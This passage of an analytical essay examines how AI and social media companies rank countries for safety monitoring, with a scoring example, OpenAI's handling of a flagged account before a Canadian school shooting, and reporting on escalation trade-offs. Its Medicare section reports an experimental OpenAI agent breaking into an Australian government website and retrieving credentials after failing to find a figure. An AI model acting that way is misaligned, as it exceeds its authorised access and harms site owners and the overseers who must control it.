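A country in the bottom tier whose language few moderators could read might never have come to Facebook's attention.

Spending was even more uneven. The New York Times reported that month that 87% of Facebook's budget for time spent classifying misinformation was for the United States, although North America had 10% of daily users. That is about 60 times as much per user as in the rest of the world (87 ÷ 10 compared with 13 ÷ 90). Facebook replied that the figures were incomplete because they left out its fact-checking partners, most of which worked outside the United States. But to close the gap, Facebook would have had to spend many times as much on those partners as on everything else in the foreign budget.

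A high rank did not guarantee good monitoring either, as the lack of hate-speech software for Tigrinya in Ethiopia showed.

Meta still raises a country's priority when conditions worsen, as it did for the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published far less than Meta about how they rank countries. But they implicitly rank countries whenever they choose where to look, as Anthropic did when it searched conversations about American politics before the 2024 elections.

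### Why quiet countries stay quiet

Suppose a company has ten reviewers, each of whom can confirm 50 harmful conversations a year, and it assigns eight to country A and two to country B. After a year it has 400 confirmed cases from A and 100 from B. These counts would be the same even if B had three times as many harmful conversations as A, provided each country had more than its reviewers could confirm. If the company then divides its reviewers in proportion to the confirmed cases, A gets eight again and B gets two, and the original division seems to have been right.

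The company could also make things worse by no longer reviewing any country with fewer than 150 cases. B would then lose its two reviewers and have no confirmed cases the next year, which would make it look like the safest country on the list. The company would also have no confirmed cases for training a better classifier for B's language.

Information from outside the company's monitoring can break this circle. Facebook's conflict databases, for example, did not depend on how many Burmese or Amharic posts its staff had read. A company can also keep one of its ten reviewers for random samples from the lowest-ranked languages, regardless of the previous year's figures. It should report a country where nobody has looked as "not measured", because managers might take a zero to mean that somebody looked and found nothing.

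### Two orders for the same warnings

Imagine that three warnings reach a company in the same week. It rates severity at 1 for a loss that money can put right, 10 for serious hardship and 100 for a risk of death. It then calculates:

score = severity × people exposed × share of cases that monitoring misses

| Warning | Complaints | Severity | People exposed | Share missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
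| Wrong refund rules for cancelled trains, in German | 900 | 1 | 100,000 | 20% | 20,000 |
| Wrong deadline for a welfare payment, in Portuguese | 60 | 10 | 30,000 | 40% | 120,000 |
| Wrong dose of fever medicine for infants, in Hausa | 3 | 100 | 5,000 | 90% | 450,000 |

Ranking by complaints puts the trains first and the medicine last, but the scores reverse that order. Weak monitoring raises a warning's score because the company cannot count on hearing more if it waits. The company will know within days if the German problem gets worse, but it may never hear about a fourth sick child.

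The ranking depends heavily on the severity scale. If the ratings were 1, 2 and 3, so that a child's death counted as only three times as bad as a lost refund, the same warnings would score 20,000, 24,000 and 13,500, and the medicine would be last again.

The number of complaints is known, but most of the other numbers in the score are guesses. The number of people exposed is especially uncertain when nobody at the company reads the language. If only 500 parents had seen the wrong dose, the score would fall to 45,000, which is below the welfare payment but still above the trains. The company uses the ranking only to decide what to check first. Three complaints are weak grounds for changing a model, but they do justify asking a Hausa-speaking nurse to read some of its answers that day.

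### The banned account in Canada

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a person in Canada who, according to Mother Jones (2026), had discussed gun violence extensively. Reviewers considered reporting the user to the police, but OpenAI banned the account without telling anyone outside the company. The same person carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026 (eWEEK, *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*). The Standard reported that the shooting killed eight people and injured 27.

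OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that its threshold for contacting the police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It said the account had not met this threshold. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a statement by the American plaintiffs' law firm Edelson, about a dozen employees had reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Victims who are suing OpenAI allege that it knew the user was planning an attack.

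The day after the shooting, OpenAI's representatives attended a previously arranged meeting with provincial officials and, according to the provincial government, did not mention the account. OpenAI contacted the federal police, the RCMP, after the attack, as the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). After the police released the perpetrator's name, OpenAI discovered that the same person had been using a second account.

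In June 2025, OpenAI had already detected the conversations and had people who could interpret them, but it did not report them to the police because they did not meet its threshold. More monitoring would not have changed that decision. Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the attack, since the police would also have had to decide what the conversations meant.

Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February, and the government threatened to intervene. Two days later O’Leary (2026), the company's vice-president for global policy, replied in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. She wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria some months earlier, so that a case could qualify even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account. OpenAI also promised to:

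- set up direct contacts with Canadian police
- get better at detecting banned users who open new accounts
- review periodically how sensitive its automated detection should be
- direct users in distress to helplines in their own country or region

OpenAI's general policy also includes the looser criteria. Direct contacts with police are harder to extend to other countries, because the company has to find the right force in each one and decide whether to trust it.

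### The Medicare portal in Australia

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI was training and evaluating internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. According to OpenAI, its task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). The model had trouble finding the figure and looked for another way in. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records.

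OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because it was reviewing earlier training runs in response to an attack by its agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. That attack became public in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed the discovery from emails and messages that the government released in November.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew |
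|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI and, once staff had read the email, the agency that runs Medicare |

The detection lag was at most 54 days, since OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The company says it then waited because it wanted to give the government a full account. But its email of 10 September wrongly reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, which the company's public statement later that month listed among the things retrieved. A short preliminary warning in August would have given the Australians four more weeks to secure the site.

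OpenAI sent the email at 2.42 am Australian time to an address where the public can report security flaws. The agency's staff noticed it almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. They began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator four days later.

*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, and that officials did not consider the incident's wider importance early because they were unsure whether it was new. The email described a website flaw, which security teams handle routinely, but an AI agent breaking in without being told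 to was more unusual.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 23 September. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and later told a parliamentary inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The company has since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned. It said its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff urgently, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). It also promised money for cyber defence and a local response team, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

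The review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines. By 10 November the government had decided to require companies to report AI breaches and to create a regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

Everyone involved read English, so language does not explain the delay in Australia or the silence in Canada. OpenAI also knew which governments to approach. Both countries could put pressure on the company afterwards. Canadian ministers got a letter of commitments within two days of their meeting, and OpenAI arranged for its chief strategy officer to fly to Australia and appear before its parliament. A small country whose health ministry has no security team might not have found the email, and its government would have had less chance of getting an apology or a local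 team.

A company could prepare by listing two contacts in each country, such as the national cyber security agency and a named official. It could send a short notice within a day or two, mark it as preliminary and correct it later. If nobody replied within a day, it would call the second contact.

### Reasons not to escalate quickly

Reporting more users to the police would mean reporting more innocent people. Suppose that 1 in a million users is planning an attack, and that software flags 90% of these users and 0.1% of everyone else. Among 100 million users, it flags 90 people who are planning an attack and about 100,000 who are not. If human reviewers report 80% of the flagged planners to the police and dismiss 99% of the others, the police receive 72 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones, or about 14 innocent people for each planner. Reviewers relying on a poor translation might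 dismiss only 90% of the innocent users, which would raise the figure to about 139.

A false report to the police can itself cause harm. OpenAI has argued that reporting users too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced. In a country where the police are violent, the harm may be worse than distress.

Closer review also reduces users' privacy, including that of the great majority who have done nothing wrong. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people were reading ChatGPT conversations, including sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. This was separate from safety review, but users who learn that people read conversations for any purpose may stop confiding in the chatbot. Elliot Taylor of ThroughLine told Reuters that people in distress share things online that they would be too embarrassed to tell a person.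 If a chatbot responds by shutting down the conversation, he said, "no one knows that happened" and the person may still be without support. Banning users may also make them harder to monitor. Reuters cites a 2025 study by New York University's Stern Centre for Business and Human Rights, which found that stricter moderation had driven sympathisers of militant groups to less regulated services such as Telegram.

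The danger is greatest where the government itself is abusive. Marple, who runs Maiden Labs, a non-profit that studies AI risk, has proposed that AI companies send suspicious activity reports to federal investigators, as banks do (SFist, 2026). If the United States required this, other governments could demand the same, including some that treat a protest as violence or a refugee's criticism as terrorism. A company without local experts would struggle to tell whether a police request was honest or an attempt to find a dissident.

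These objections apply mainly to telling the authorities. They are much weaker against escalating a case inside the company, where a wrong guess wastes an hour of someone's time and lets one more person read the user's conversation. A company can therefore set a low threshold for sending a conversation to someone who knows the country, and a much higher one for giving a user's name to the police.

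A company can sometimes warn the people in danger without naming anybody. In the Lagos case, it could tell a Nigerian peace group that someone in the city had drafted a notice giving northern traders until Friday to leave a market. The group could then alert the traders' association, and the company would not have to identify the user to the group or the police.
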